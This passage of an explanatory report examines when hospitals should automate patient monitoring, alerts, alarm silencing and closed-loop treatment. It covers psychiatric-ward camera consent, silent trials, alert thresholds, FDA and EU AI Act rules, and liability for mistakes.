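The reviewers need testing too. Morey and his colleagues argue that hospitals should test people and software together, using cases in which the software does well, badly and somewhere in between. In a training session, a hospital could give its screening nurses 50 old records in which the alert was plainly wrong and count how many of those alerts they dismiss. It should mix in some correct alerts and a few patients who were clearly deteriorating but had low scores, since nobody will ask the nurses to look at those patients on an ordinary night.

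## Which steps should be automated, and which should a person decide?

The case for automating patient monitoring rests on three premises:

1. Patients on general wards go unobserved for most of the day, and some of them deteriorate in that time.
2. Software can watch all of them, all the time.
3. If automation lowers the total harm from misses and false alarms, a hospital that keeps its old practice lets patients die who could have lived.

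The first premise is hard to dispute. Gabriel, Rehani and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous patient monitoring with AI*, cite a finding that nurses spend 37% of their shift on patient care. At that rate, a nurse with five patients gives each of them about 53 minutes in a 12-hour shift. Doctors, assistants and visitors look in too, but at night there may be nobody for hours. (All six authors work for LookDeep Health, which makes cameras that watch patients at risk of falling, so they have an interest in this gap.)

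The second premise is only partly true, because software tracks readings rather than the patients themselves. LookDeep's camera analyses one picture a second and counts the people in the room to work out whether the patient is alone. Its hourly record of time alone was about 82% accurate when compared with logs that people made from video of ten patients. A score that reuses a blood pressure from four hours ago isn't monitoring the patient's current blood pressure.

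The third premise is conditional, and the trials of alerts partly settle whether its condition holds. Fewer patients died when hospitals added the CONCERN icon, the Saudi-led sepsis alert or the Taiwanese electrocardiogram alert to their usual care. These results support using software alongside a nurse's rounds, but they aren't evidence for dropping the rounds.

### Signs that never reach the record

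Ziad Obermeyer, a professor at Berkeley who studies medical algorithms, told Scientific American that models will never have all the information a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers a question. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who criticised the BioButton, sometimes feels uneasy about a patient because of how their skin looks or feels. Elven Mitchell, the rapid response nurse in Modesto, says he can see that some patients are doing badly even when their blood tests and monitor don't show it.

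This is a good reason for nurses to keep visiting patients in person, but it hardly justifies leaving patients unmonitored between visits, when no nurse is in the room to notice clammy skin.

Software may also do better with slow changes. In Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, Goettl, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, describes a heart rate that rises from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. NEWS would give those readings 0, 1, 1 and 2 points, so the pulse would add only one point to the score before the last reading. A model that uses trends could trigger a warning at 107. Goettl is enthusiastic about such warnings for sepsis, but he worries that companies build tools for nurses without consulting them.

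It's hard to know how often a nurse's unease is right, because people remember the times it came before a collapse better than the many times it didn't. The interns who knew their patients predicted deterioration no better than the Rothman Index, but they flagged different patients. A hospital should therefore let any nurse call the team because she is worried, whatever the patient's score.

### Would more nurses be better?

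Hospitals say that AI eases burnout and understaffing, while nurses' unions say that it overrides nurses' expertise and makes care worse, according to Euronews (2025). The unions' more basic complaint is that current practice looks poor because hospitals employ too few nurses, and that they should hire more. In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, 60% of the 2,300 respondents did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The respondents were union members who chose to reply, so nurses in general may trust their employers more.

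In the AI Now Institute report *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park (2026) call the nursing shortage a myth. They also argue that technical benchmarks aren't enough to judge a tool, because it changes what nurses do and who has power over them.

The unions have a strong case on cost. Saville and colleagues estimated that ending understaffing in English hospitals would cost £2,778 per QALY, well below what the health service usually pays. If Wells and Park are right that the nurses exist, American hospitals have little excuse not to hire them.

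More nurses would not close the gap between checks. If a ward doubled its nurses and they spent their time in the same way, each patient would get 107 minutes of care in a 12-hour shift instead of 53, and would still be without a nurse for 85% of the shift. Extra nurses can, however, answer the alert, start the antibiotics and stay with the patient. A ward that finds more deteriorating patients needs more people to treat them, so the software's benefit depends partly on the staffing that the unions are asking for.

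The two remedies compete mainly for money. A hospital could buy the software and cut nursing posts to pay for it, but no trial described here tested that approach. Kaiser Permanente instead added nurses along with its alerts.

### Fading skills and shared failures

Another objection is that staff who rely on software will lose the ability to manage without it. Lynn (2019), in *Artificial intelligence systems for complex decision-making in acute care medicine*, argues that doctors and nurses will see less need to learn how diseases develop if a system gives them only its conclusion. They would then supervise the system poorly during the decades when it still needs supervision. This is an opinion, and Lynn doesn't measure any loss of skill, but the mechanism is plausible.

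A lost skill matters if someone will need it again. Few hospitals would suffer if nurses forgot how to work out a NEWS total on paper, provided they could relearn it from a card in five minutes. But learning to recognise that a patient is struggling to breathe takes years of practice. Gaube, Langer and colleagues point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that a person can take over from a failed system only if they already know what is going on. A ward could maintain that knowledge by having nurses assess some patients before they see the score, and by running a shift without the software a few times a year.

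A related worry is that a single fault could stop the software on every ward, when staff are least used to working without it. For a rough calculation, suppose a hospital has 20,000 ward stays a year, averaging five days each, and the software prevents three deaths per 1,000 stays, which is Kaiser Permanente's estimate. It would then prevent 60 deaths a year. To cancel that benefit, a failure lasting three and a half days would have to cause about 60 extra deaths among the fewer than 500 patients on the wards in that time.

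That could hardly happen while nurses still did their rounds. A silent fault is more dangerous, because it could last for months while staff kept trusting the software. The risk of shared failure is therefore a reason to keep the rounds and check that alerts are still arriving, not to give up the software.

### Cameras in psychiatric bedrooms

Some patients don't want to be watched at all. The hardest case is Oxevision, a camera system for psychiatric wards made by LIO Health, formerly Oxehealth. About half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run these wards, have used it, according to data cited in LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients to be examined*. An infrared camera in the bedroom measures pulse and breathing rate and alerts staff to unusual activity. Staff see a 15-second video when they take a reading. Oppenheim's *NHS must stop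 filming mental health patients in bedrooms* reported that the system recorded continuously and kept the video for 24 to 72 hours.

The appeal of camera monitoring is clearest at night. Staff on these wards check patients at set intervals, partly to prevent suicide, but a check may wake someone who badly needs sleep. A camera can count a patient's breaths without anyone opening the door.

#### The evidence

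LIO Health's head of patient safety, Laura Cozens, has cited 1,774 incidents in which the system helped staff respond to patients who might otherwise have come to serious harm. It is hard to judge the system by that figure without knowing how many of those patients staff would have found anyway, how many others it missed, and how many false alarms it raised.

The opponents' figures should be read with the same caution. The Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into deaths under mental health services in Essex, heard that five patients at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years while the system was monitoring them. UA.News' *Families call for ban on cameras in England's psychiatric wards* reports this, citing the Guardian. Without knowing how many patients were monitored and how many died in rooms with no camera, nobody can tell whether the cameras made deaths more or less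 likely.

Independent reviewers have found only weak evidence for surveillance technology on psychiatric wards. A systematic review requested by NHS England found that the evidence did not support using it to improve safety or care, or to save money. Edwards's *Mental health services in Essex* reports that two statistical experts told the inquiry there was "only limited and cautious support" for Oxevision. *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Oxevision, also lists a critique of a meta-analysis, which finds no statistically significant association with four of five measures of patient safety.

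Cozens told the inquiry that this evidence doesn't prove the system is ineffective or unsafe. She is right, because the studies are too weak to prove either. But the system intrudes on patients and its benefit is uncertain, so the company should have to show that benefit.

#### Consent

In its *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* (February 2025), NHS England tells hospitals always to seek consent from a patient who can give it, and never to apply such technology to a whole ward by default. Practice has varied widely. The table draws on the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026). Staff use a seclusion room to isolate a patient who may harm others, and the police can bring someone to a crisis suite for assessment.

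| Trust | Where it has used Oxevision | Consent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| North East London | Bedrooms, seclusion rooms and crisis suites | Not required at first; later required in bedrooms | Stopped on most wards after a review in 2025; still on by default in seclusion rooms and crisis suites |
| Oxford Health | Bedrooms and seclusion rooms | Required, with exceptions for patients who lack capacity | 25 of 26 wards, counting one due in June 2026 |
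| East London | Seclusion rooms only | Not always sought | Still in use on 13 wards |
| South London and Maudsley | One seclusion room and one patient's separate unit | Not sought | Ended in 2022 for unrelated reasons |

North East London and Oxford Health reached nearly opposite decisions about bedrooms, and neither had good data on outcomes. North East London's review found too little evidence that the system achieved its aims. Oxford Health's benefits analysis reported generally positive feedback from staff and patients, but the trust had lost access to its clinical records systems and could not report outcomes properly.

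Consent is also a limited safeguard on a locked ward, because a patient who wants to go home may agree to monitoring in order to look cooperative. North East London's reviewers found little evidence that patients' consent had been informed, voluntary and free of coercion.

In Channel 4 News' *Why cameras in mental health bedrooms are under scrutiny*, a mental health worker who later became a patient says staff used the camera after she had refused it. She moved her mattress into the shower room, the only place out of its view, and slept there even though the shower came on every couple of hours. LIO Health told Channel 4 it supports explicit consent but doesn't tell hospitals how to use its product.

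For some patients, the camera may also worsen the illness that brought them to hospital. Sophie Alderman, who killed herself at an Essex hospital in 2022, feared being spied on, and her mother believes that the camera added to her paranoia. A finger sensor on a surgical ward may be a nuisance, but it rarely makes the patient's illness worse. The usual table of misses and false alarms omits this harm, which can affect a patient who never triggers an alert.

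#### When watching is the treatment

A nurse who takes a pulse on a surgical ward is mostly collecting a number, but on a psychiatric ward the visit itself can be treatment. Priya Singh, a solicitor for bereaved families, says in Channel 4 News' *The mental health patients being monitored by controversial camera system* that seeing a patient move around isn't enough, because somebody has to go in and ask whether they are distressed and want help. A nurse who does this measures, assesses and treats in one visit, so replacing her with a camera automates the measurement but removes the assessment and treatment.

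Guidance from both NHS England and the regulator rules out replacing staff with the technology. The Care Quality Commission's *Brief guide* (2025) tells inspectors that hospitals should not use it to reduce staff. LIO Health agrees that it was never meant to replace nurses. Yet Peter Mant, a lawyer for more than 70 families, told the inquiry that remote monitoring too often took the place of direct observation. Even a well-trained nurse who is tired at 4 am can rely on a green square on a screen instead of checking the patient.

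Critics disagree about the remedy. A later update to Rethink Mental Illness' *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023) calls for a pause until hospitals can show that they follow NHS England's principles. NSUN, a charity led by people who have used mental health services, objects that the principles are not binding on hospitals. At the inquiry's hearings in July 2026, a lawyer for bereaved families asked for the system's use on psychiatric wards to end nationally. The chair, Kate Lampard, was considering whether to make interim recommendations.

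A ban would also deny the camera to patients who prefer it to hourly visits at night. The better rule for bedrooms seems to be that the camera stays off unless the patient asks for it, and that someone outside the team that decides on discharge explains the option. The evidence of benefit is much too weak to justify overriding a refusal. The decision is harder for seclusion rooms, because a patient there may be in immediate physical danger and too distressed for staff to approach safely. Even so, North East London concluded only that the cameras should stay there under tighter controls.

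### Harm done and harm allowed

The third premise assumes that only the total matters. Suppose an automated system would save three patients a year who would otherwise have died, but would kill one who would have gone home well. Deaths would fall by two, but the fourth patient's family could say that the hospital killed him. Under the old practice, the other three families could say only that the hospital failed to save their relatives, which many people think is a less serious complaint.

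The best reply is that nobody knows on the day of admission which of the four they would be. Every patient has a better chance of surviving with the system, so all of them would have reason to choose it. Doctors already make this trade-off when they give drugs that prevent blood clots but sometimes cause fatal bleeding.

This reply holds only if the risk is spread across all patients. If the one death a year always came from the few patients on dialysis, because the software started fluids that their kidneys couldn't clear, those patients would be worse off with the system and would have no reason to accept it. The same goes for people with dark skin if a device adjusts their oxygen using a sensor that reads too high for them. A hospital that justifies the system by a fall in total deaths should therefore check that it doesn't leave any identifiable group worse off.

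Someone who still thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one can give it extra weight. The system in the example remains worthwhile if one caused death counts as much as two that the hospital fails to prevent, but not if it counts as more than three. Some extra weight is reasonable, partly because patients who fear a hospital might harm them may stay away. Unlimited weight would rule out surgery, because surgery sometimes kills patients.

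When the software misses a problem, whether that counts as causing harm or failing to prevent it can depend on what else the hospital has changed. If nurses still do their rounds and the software overlooks an internal bleed, the software has failed to help. If the hospital cancelled the 2 am round because it trusted the software, and the nurse would have found the bleed, the hospital has caused the harm. People who give extra weight to caused harm therefore have a further reason to insist that software supplement the rounds rather than replace them.

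### Judging each step

Most of these objections apply far more to some uses of software than to others. A hospital can decide whether to automate each step by considering whether staff can undo a mistake, how much time there is for a person to check first, and what that person would add.

| Step | Can staff undo a mistake? | Time to check first | What a person adds | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
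| Measuring | Yes, by repeating the reading | Usually plenty | A look at the patient | Device, with nurses' visits kept |
| Adding an alert | Yes, by dismissing it | Not needed | Knowledge of the patient | Software |
| Silencing an alarm | Only if somebody notices | Seconds | A look at the patient | Person, until the software passes a strict test |
| Summoning the team | Mostly, by sending it back | Minutes | A bedside assessment | Software for the highest scores, and any nurse at any time |
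| Changing treatment | Depends on the treatment | Minutes to hours | The cause of the problem | Device for small, quickly reversible changes; doctor for the rest |

#### Measuring and adding alerts

Measuring is the easiest step to automate. A sensor records a sleeping patient's vital signs without the disturbance of a nurse's visit, which would alter them, and anyone who doubts a reading can repeat it. Sensors measure some vital signs less accurately than others, so a nurse should confirm an odd reading by hand.

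An added alert is nearly as safe, because if it is false, the nurse who checks on the patient will find nothing wrong. TechTarget's *How smart rooms are supporting virtual nursing operations* describes cameras at Sanford Health, an American hospital group, that give a visual cue to a staff member watching several rooms when a patient may fall. If the cue is wrong, the staff member has only looked at one screen a little sooner than they otherwise would have. Having someone approve each cue first would take as long as answering it.

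The danger of added alerts is that there can be too many of them. So even though nobody approves each alert, a person should choose the threshold and raise it if staff can't keep up.

Nurses also want a say over the score itself. Advisory Board (2024) reports that 40% of nurses whose hospitals use automated predictions said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement. A hospital has good reason to keep scores fixed, because it can't measure the accuracy of a number that staff have altered. But nurses who disagree with a score should be able to record their own rating beside it and act on that rating.

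#### Silencing an alarm

In intensive care, software that removes alarms could do more good than software that adds them, but its mistakes are harder to notice. When it wrongly silences an alarm, nobody goes to the bedside, so nobody learns that something was wrong. If the patient collapses an hour later, staff may assume there was no warning.

People also silence alarms they shouldn't. Elise Sebastian, who was 16, died by suicide on an Essex ward in 2021 after staff had silenced an Oxevision alarm and failed to check on her adequately. Her case came to light because she died, but when a patient survives, a wrongly muted alarm usually goes unnoticed, whether a person or software muted it.

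A silencing system therefore needs stronger proof than an alerting system, and that proof takes much more data. After staff have checked 100 alerts at the bedside, a hospital has a fair idea of how often an alerting system is right. For a silencing system, it needs to know what share of important alarms the system would silence. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a system silences none of *n* important alarms in a test, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To show that the system silences fewer than one in 1,000, the hospital has to test it on about 3,000 important alarms and find that it silences none of them.

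How long that takes depends on how many alarms require action. We can estimate it for a 20-bed intensive care unit where finger sensors raise 83 alarms per patient per day, using the lowest and highest published figures for non-actionable alarms.

| Alarms that need action | Alarms to review for 3,000 that matter | Time in a 20-bed unit |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | About 11,500 | 1 week |
| 1% | About 300,000 | 6 months |

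The second unit could benefit most from silencing alarms, but it would also be the hardest place to prove that silencing is safe. It would have about 17 important alarms a day, so even under the strict limit of one in 1,000 wrongly silenced, it could miss one about every two months. With a limit of one in 100, it could miss one about every six days.

The test need not endanger anyone, because the software can run in the background and mark the alarms it would have silenced while they all still sound. Staff then record which ones needed action.

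Hospitals can also choose forms of silencing that are easier to reverse, such as a short delay, or have the software send doubtful alarms to the nurse's phone instead of sounding them in the room. Any silence, whether a person or a program starts it, should expire after a few minutes, and the record should keep every suppressed alarm.

A remote nurse who dismisses an alert silences it, just as a program can, even though having her review alerts looks like a safeguard. The hospital should follow up the patients whose alerts she dismissed as carefully as if a program had dismissed them.

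#### Summoning the team

An automatic call to the rapid response team is a stronger form of added alert. If the call is wrong, the team sees a well patient and leaves, but it has lost time it could have spent with another patient. The right degree of automation therefore depends on how busy the team is.

When a patient's score is very high, the system should call the response team at once. A person checking first could add little in a few minutes from the record alone, and the patient may not be able to wait that long. When the score is just above the threshold, a bedside nurse may know that the patient has just climbed the stairs, or that he is dying and has asked for no more intensive treatment. She can reach him before the team does and cancel the call.

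Anyone should be able to call the team, because an unnecessary visit is usually a smaller mistake than a missed one, but only someone who has seen the patient should be able to call it off. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A nurse would be in that position if she had to answer for a patient but couldn't summon help until the software also flagged the patient.

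#### Changing treatment

For a few treatments, closed-loop control has better evidence than its reputation suggests. In *Automatic versus manual oxygen administration in the emergency department*, L'Her, Dias and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 187 patients to have their oxygen adjusted by the FreeO2 device or by staff for three hours. Patients spent 81% of the time within their target range for blood oxygen with the device and 51% without it. Most of the gain came from avoiding too much oxygen, which patients had 4% of the time with the device and 22% without it. The target was 92 to 96% for most patients but 88 to 92% for those with high carbon dioxide in their blood, whom extra oxygen can harm.

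Bally, Thabit and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery for Glycemic Control in Noncritical Care*, tested automatic insulin delivery in 136 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Blood sugar was in range 66% of the time with automatic delivery and 42% under usual care, and no patient in either group had severely low blood sugar. Desebbe, Rinehart and colleagues (2022), in *Control of Postoperative Hypotension Using a Closed-Loop System for Norepinephrine Infusion*, tested automatic dosing of a vasopressor in 40 patients after heart surgery. Over two hours, patients had low blood pressure 1.4% of the time with the controller and 12.5% when nurses adjusted the drug.

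A machine can keep a patient's readings steadier than a nurse with several patients, who can't adjust a dose every minute. But these trials measured how long readings stayed in the target range, and none was large enough to show whether fewer patients died. The evidence on low blood pressure after surgery showed that correcting an abnormal reading doesn't always prevent the harm associated with it.

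Automation is reasonable for these treatments because the device measures the result soon after each change and can correct a mistake with the next one. Oxygen takes effect within a minute or two and a vasopressor within several. Insulin is slower, and a dose already under the skin can't be removed, so an insulin controller has to adjust doses more cautiously. Lynn observes that many medical decisions are discovered to be wrong only days later, when the patient fails to recover. A controller would get that feedback too late to help the patient.

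A good controller can also hide deterioration. Suppose the woman recovering from bowel surgery develops pneumonia while an automatic device holds her oxygen saturation at 94%. As her lungs get worse, the device raises the flow from two litres a minute to ten. The saturation alarm stays silent because her saturation is normal. NEWS doesn't change either, since it adds 2 points for extra oxygen at any flow. A nurse adjusting the flow by hand would have started to worry after turning it up five times.

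Similarly, if a patient is bleeding, a vasopressor can keep blood pressure at 65 for a while as the blood loss continues. A person should investigate why the patient needs more of the drug, because the controller can't.

The most important safeguard is an alarm on the dose as well as on the reading. A doctor should decide whether to start the controller, choose the target and set a maximum dose. The device should alert someone well before it reaches that maximum. It should also stop making changes and sound an alarm if the sensor's signal is missing or implausible, because otherwise a slipped sensor could lead it to give the wrong dose. If the sensor overestimates oxygen in patients with dark skin, the doctor may need to set a higher target for them or check the reading against a blood sample.

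Requiring a person to approve every change would be a poor substitute for these limits. In the Imperial College simulation, physicians would have let through about one in six plainly unsafe recommendations, and a fixed maximum would have blocked many of the overdoses regardless of the physician's decision. A maximum would not prevent doses that were too low, which is another reason for the device to keep measuring.

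Someone who has examined the patient and has the authority to refuse should decide whether to give a large, single treatment. A litre of fluid can't be taken back from a patient whose kidneys don't work, and an operation can't be undone. Sepsis needs fast treatment, but a nurse or doctor at the bedside can look for a dialysis catheter in a few seconds. Software can reasonably call them to the room and have the fluid ready.

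## What must be shown before a system is switched on, and who answers when it fails?

After deciding which steps to automate, a hospital still has to find out whether the software works on its own wards. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before outside researchers reported how many cases it missed. The safest way to begin testing is with the alerts hidden from staff.

### A trial that staff can't see

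In a silent trial, the software scores current patients and records each alert it would have sent, but shows nothing to staff. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues describe a plan for a six-month silent trial of SERP, the Singapore triage score. Triage nurses would keep using their existing scale and would never see the new score. The plan resembles a scheme by McCradden and colleagues, in which researchers explore stored data, then run the model silently, and only then let clinicians use it.

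During a silent trial, the software has to work with the record as it stands at that moment, despite the late entries and gaps that a study of stored records can hide. The hospital also learns how many alerts to expect each day, but not whether staff would answer them.

The trial's length should depend on how many patients deteriorate. In the invented hospital with 250 ward patients, about five deteriorate each day. Two months would give roughly 300 cases, enough to measure a sensitivity of 70% to within about five percentage points, and six months would narrow that to three. But if only a tenth of the cases were in patients under 40, the margin for that group would still be about nine points after six months, so the hospital could miss a lower sensitivity in younger patients.

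If the alerts would prevent 60 deaths a year, as in the earlier rough calculation, waiting also leads to about five preventable deaths a month. That is a good reason to end the trial once it has answered its question, but a weak reason to skip it, because the hospital doesn't yet know that the software works.

### Choosing a threshold

The silent trial gives the hospital the figures it needs to set its own threshold. For SERP, one study found that a score of 26 out of 59 gave the best combination of sensitivity and specificity. If "best" means the highest sum of the two, as it usually does, the rule also sets how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. When 20 of 1,000 patients are going to deteriorate, one more percentage point of sensitivity catches 0.2 more of them, while one more point of specificity spares 9.8 patients a false alarm. A hospital that adds the percentages is therefore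 treating a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone there believes it is. On a ward where 10% of patients deteriorate, the same rule would treat a miss as nine times as bad.

It's more useful to work out what the hospital gains and loses with each change in the threshold. eCART, the score that did best at Yale, comes with default thresholds of 93 and 97. The consultancy Innolitics has republished the figures from its clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). When eCART ran live, 14.2% of alerts were right at a threshold of 97 and 8.9% at 93, while sensitivity was 34% and 49%. From these figures, each additional true alert that a hospital gains by moving from 97 to 93 brings about 20 more false ones. A hospital with a busy response team might reasonably stay at 97. (The figures count every score, so a hospital that silences repeat alerts would get a different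 ratio.)

### Switching on ward by ward

The hospital can then make the alerts visible on a few wards at a time, in random order, while the software keeps running silently on the rest. If the wards with the keenest staff go first, nobody can separate the effect of the software from the effect of their enthusiasm.

Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues thought a randomised trial of SERP wasn't feasible. In Singapore, two senior physicians must certify that an emergency patient can join a trial without consent, which would be impractical in a crowded department. Sicker patients might also be less likely to consent, and the paperwork could delay care. These are strong objections to randomising individual patients, but much weaker ones to randomising wards, as the CONCERN and SCREEN trials did. They also object that a nurse's judgement is part of the existing triage scale, so a trial that compared the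 scale with SERP alone would be unrealistic. Researchers could avoid this by comparing nurses who see the SERP score with nurses who don't.

A single hospital can't expect to prove from its own rollout that the alerts save lives. Suppose 2% of ward patients die and the software would reduce that to 1.7%. The hospital would need about 32,000 stays in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is more than three years of patients. It can learn much sooner how long staff take to reach a flagged patient, what they find there, and whether patients on other wards wait longer for the team.

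### Why a good system can look inaccurate

Once staff act on the alerts, the software's accuracy becomes much harder to measure. When they prevent a deterioration, the alert that prompted them looks like a false alarm. An unnecessary move to intensive care can also make a false alarm look correct.

This table returns to the invented system that raises 164 alerts per 1,000 patient-days. The software is the same in every row.

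| What staff do after the alerts | Alerts followed by "deterioration" | Misses | Apparent sensitivity | Alerts that look right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the trial is silent | 14 | 6 | 70% | 9% |
| Prevent half of the flagged deteriorations | 7 | 6 | 54% | 4% |
| Prevent none, and move 10 extra patients to intensive care | 24 | 6 | 80% | 15% |

The hospital in the second row has the best patient outcomes but the worst accuracy figures. A manager who looked only at accuracy might switch the system off there, but would keep it on at the hospital in the third row, where it has not helped anyone.

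The same problem can damage the next version of the software. If developers retrain the model on records made after the alerts began, patients whom staff rescued will appear never to have deteriorated. The new model could then classify readings like theirs as low-risk.

Even a silent trial has a mild form of this problem. When nurses or doctors rescue a patient without the software's help, an alert about that patient will look false. The software didn't cause this distortion, though, so a silent trial remains the best baseline a hospital will get.

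The number of missed patients is the same in every row of the table because the software sent no alert that could have changed what happened to them. The hospital can therefore keep counting patients who had no alert before they died, went to intensive care unexpectedly or had a cardiac arrest. This count should rise if staff trusted the software and began to watch unflagged patients less closely. It would also rise if patients were sicker that winter, which is a good reason to keep a few wards on silent running for a while.

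### A rule for switching off

Staff should agree in advance what would make them stop using the system, because it is hard to be objective about it after the hospital has paid for it. The invented hospital expects about 41 alerts a day. It might require a technician to look for a fault the same day if there are fewer than 20 or more than 60. It expects 10 or 11 misses a week, and chance alone would seldom push that above 20. If a week had more than 20, the hospital could review every missed case, and after a second such week it could switch the alerts off. These limits are illustrative, and each hospital would have to base its own on the variation in its silent trial.

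Switching off a useful system harms patients too, so the response should fit the problem. If the laboratory changes its units and every patient suddenly seems to have kidney failure, the hospital should stop the alerts within minutes. If accuracy falls slowly, there is time to try a different threshold before switching the system off.

The hospital should name a person who checks these figures and can switch the system off without waiting for a committee. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a clinician correcting one output, from systemic oversight, in which developers or managers look for trends across many cases and change the system. A bedside nurse can provide real-time oversight but has no way to see that alerts have halved across the hospital.

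### When American law treats an alert as a medical device

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring device.
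2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without giving a specific diagnosis or directive.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of its advice independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA generally treats software that alerts staff to deterioration as a medical device. It reasons that someone making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. Its examples include software that detects sepsis from a patient's record and raises an alarm, and software that uses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to alert staff to deterioration.

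Whether the FDA oversees a program can depend on how soon the predicted event would occur. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, weight, smoking and a blood test. It does intend to oversee a similar program as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. How often a ward takes readings also matters, because the FDA doesn't generally treat routine vital signs from separate checks as a pattern but does treat hourly readings as one.

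The FDA revised this guidance twice in January 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the 6 January version as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but the law firm Covington (2026) concluded that it was not a fundamental shift towards deregulation. According to the National Law Review, that version removed most of the language that made time-critical software automatically fail the condition about directives. A corrected version on 29 January removed another such reference. The revisions change little for ward alerts, because the agency still holds that time-critical software fails the condition about independent review.

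The guidance is not legally binding, and a hospital shouldn't assume that the FDA has reviewed every score in use. Toro-Tobon notes that risk scores in emergency departments are often local products that no regulator oversees.

The FDA recommends that developers who want their software to qualify for the exemption provide a plain description of its inputs, the patients whose data were used to develop the model, and the test results. The software should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. A hospital could ask for the same from the maker of a product that counts as a device. A nurse who saw that an alert was based on a single blood pressure reading of 78, between two normal ones, would know to repeat the measurement before calling anyone.

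### What the FDA has authorised

The FDA has authorised at least three prediction systems of this kind since 2024.

| System | Date and route | What it predicts | Limit on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis ImmunoScore | 2 April 2024, De Novo | Sepsis | Not the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis |
| eCART, version 5 | 21 June 2024, 510(k) | Death or transfer to intensive care from a ward | No treatment decision on the score alone |
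| Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device | 30 April 2026, 510(k) | Sepsis | No pre-approved plan for later changes |

The De Novo route is for new types of device, and the FDA (2024) used it to create a category for sepsis software when it authorised ImmunoScore. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces the definition, which allows such software to include alarms but treats it as an aid to diagnosis. Under the 510(k) route, a company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. AgileMD mainly compared eCART with CLEWICU, which predicts breathing failure and unstable circulation in intensive care patients. It did not have to show that eCART reduces deaths, so a hospital shouldn't read the clearance as evidence that it does.

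eCART's clearance also limits how far a hospital can automate measurement with it. The software uses only vital signs that a nurse or another health professional has confirmed, and ignores readings that stream from a monitor until somebody does so. This should remove some of the false readings from slipped cuffs and loose sensors. But a ward that bought continuous sensors and cut its rounds would leave eCART with less to work on, since each unconfirmed reading would count for nothing.

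News reports can overstate what a clearance means. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* describes the Bayesian system, although ImmunoScore was authorised two years earlier. Bayesian Health (2026) makes the narrower claim that its product is the first *continuous* AI sepsis monitor to get 510(k) clearance. CIDRAP also cites a study of more than 764,000 patient encounters, in which sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts. That figure seems to compare alerts that staff acted on with alerts they didn't, so it can't show what would have happened without the software. Staff may have responded more readily to the patients they could help most.

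FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the Bayesian clearance took almost 14 months and came without a "predetermined change control plan", which lets a company make certain agreed changes without a new application. A substantial change to the model may therefore need another review. That protects hospitals from silent updates, but it could delay the repair of a model that has become less accurate.

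### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't remove. Under the article, overseers should be aware of automation bias and able to disregard the system's output or stop it.

Hospitals could easily satisfy such a duty on paper with little benefit, given how many errors reviewers missed in experiments. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight counts as effective only if it makes harm rarer or less severe. By that standard, a remote nurse who clicks "approve" on 40 alerts a shift may be less effective than a technician who notices that the alerts have stopped. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each alert before it goes out, so a system that calls the response team automatically could comply if people monitored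 it properly.

The duty does not yet apply to high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review. The later date is meant for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, which should include monitoring software that counts as a medical device.

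### Who answers for a mistake

In a negligence case, a court usually asks whether a person or hospital took reasonable care, and whether a lapse caused the harm. No published ruling seems to have applied this test to an AI alert about a deteriorating ward patient, so any answer about who would be liable is a prediction.

Suppose a nurse follows a sepsis alert and gives a large dose of fluid to a patient on dialysis. She may be at fault if the patient's dialysis catheter was in plain view. But the hospital would bear much of the blame if its protocol was to start fluids on the alert alone, especially if regulators had cleared the product on the condition that treatment decisions not be based only on its score. The manufacturer could cite the same condition in its defence.

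A nurse who overrides a correct alert is in a more awkward position, because the record will show that the software was right. She could be liable for the delay in treatment, which is one reason Toro-Tobon argues that keeping a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility from developers to clinicians. It would be unfair to judge her by the outcome alone. If nine alerts in ten are false, a nurse who examines the patient and finds nothing wrong will usually be right to dismiss the alert. A short note of what she saw would be her best evidence of reasonable care.

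She could also call the team for all 164 alerts because she fears blame, and the hospital would then be paying for a reviewer who filters out nothing.

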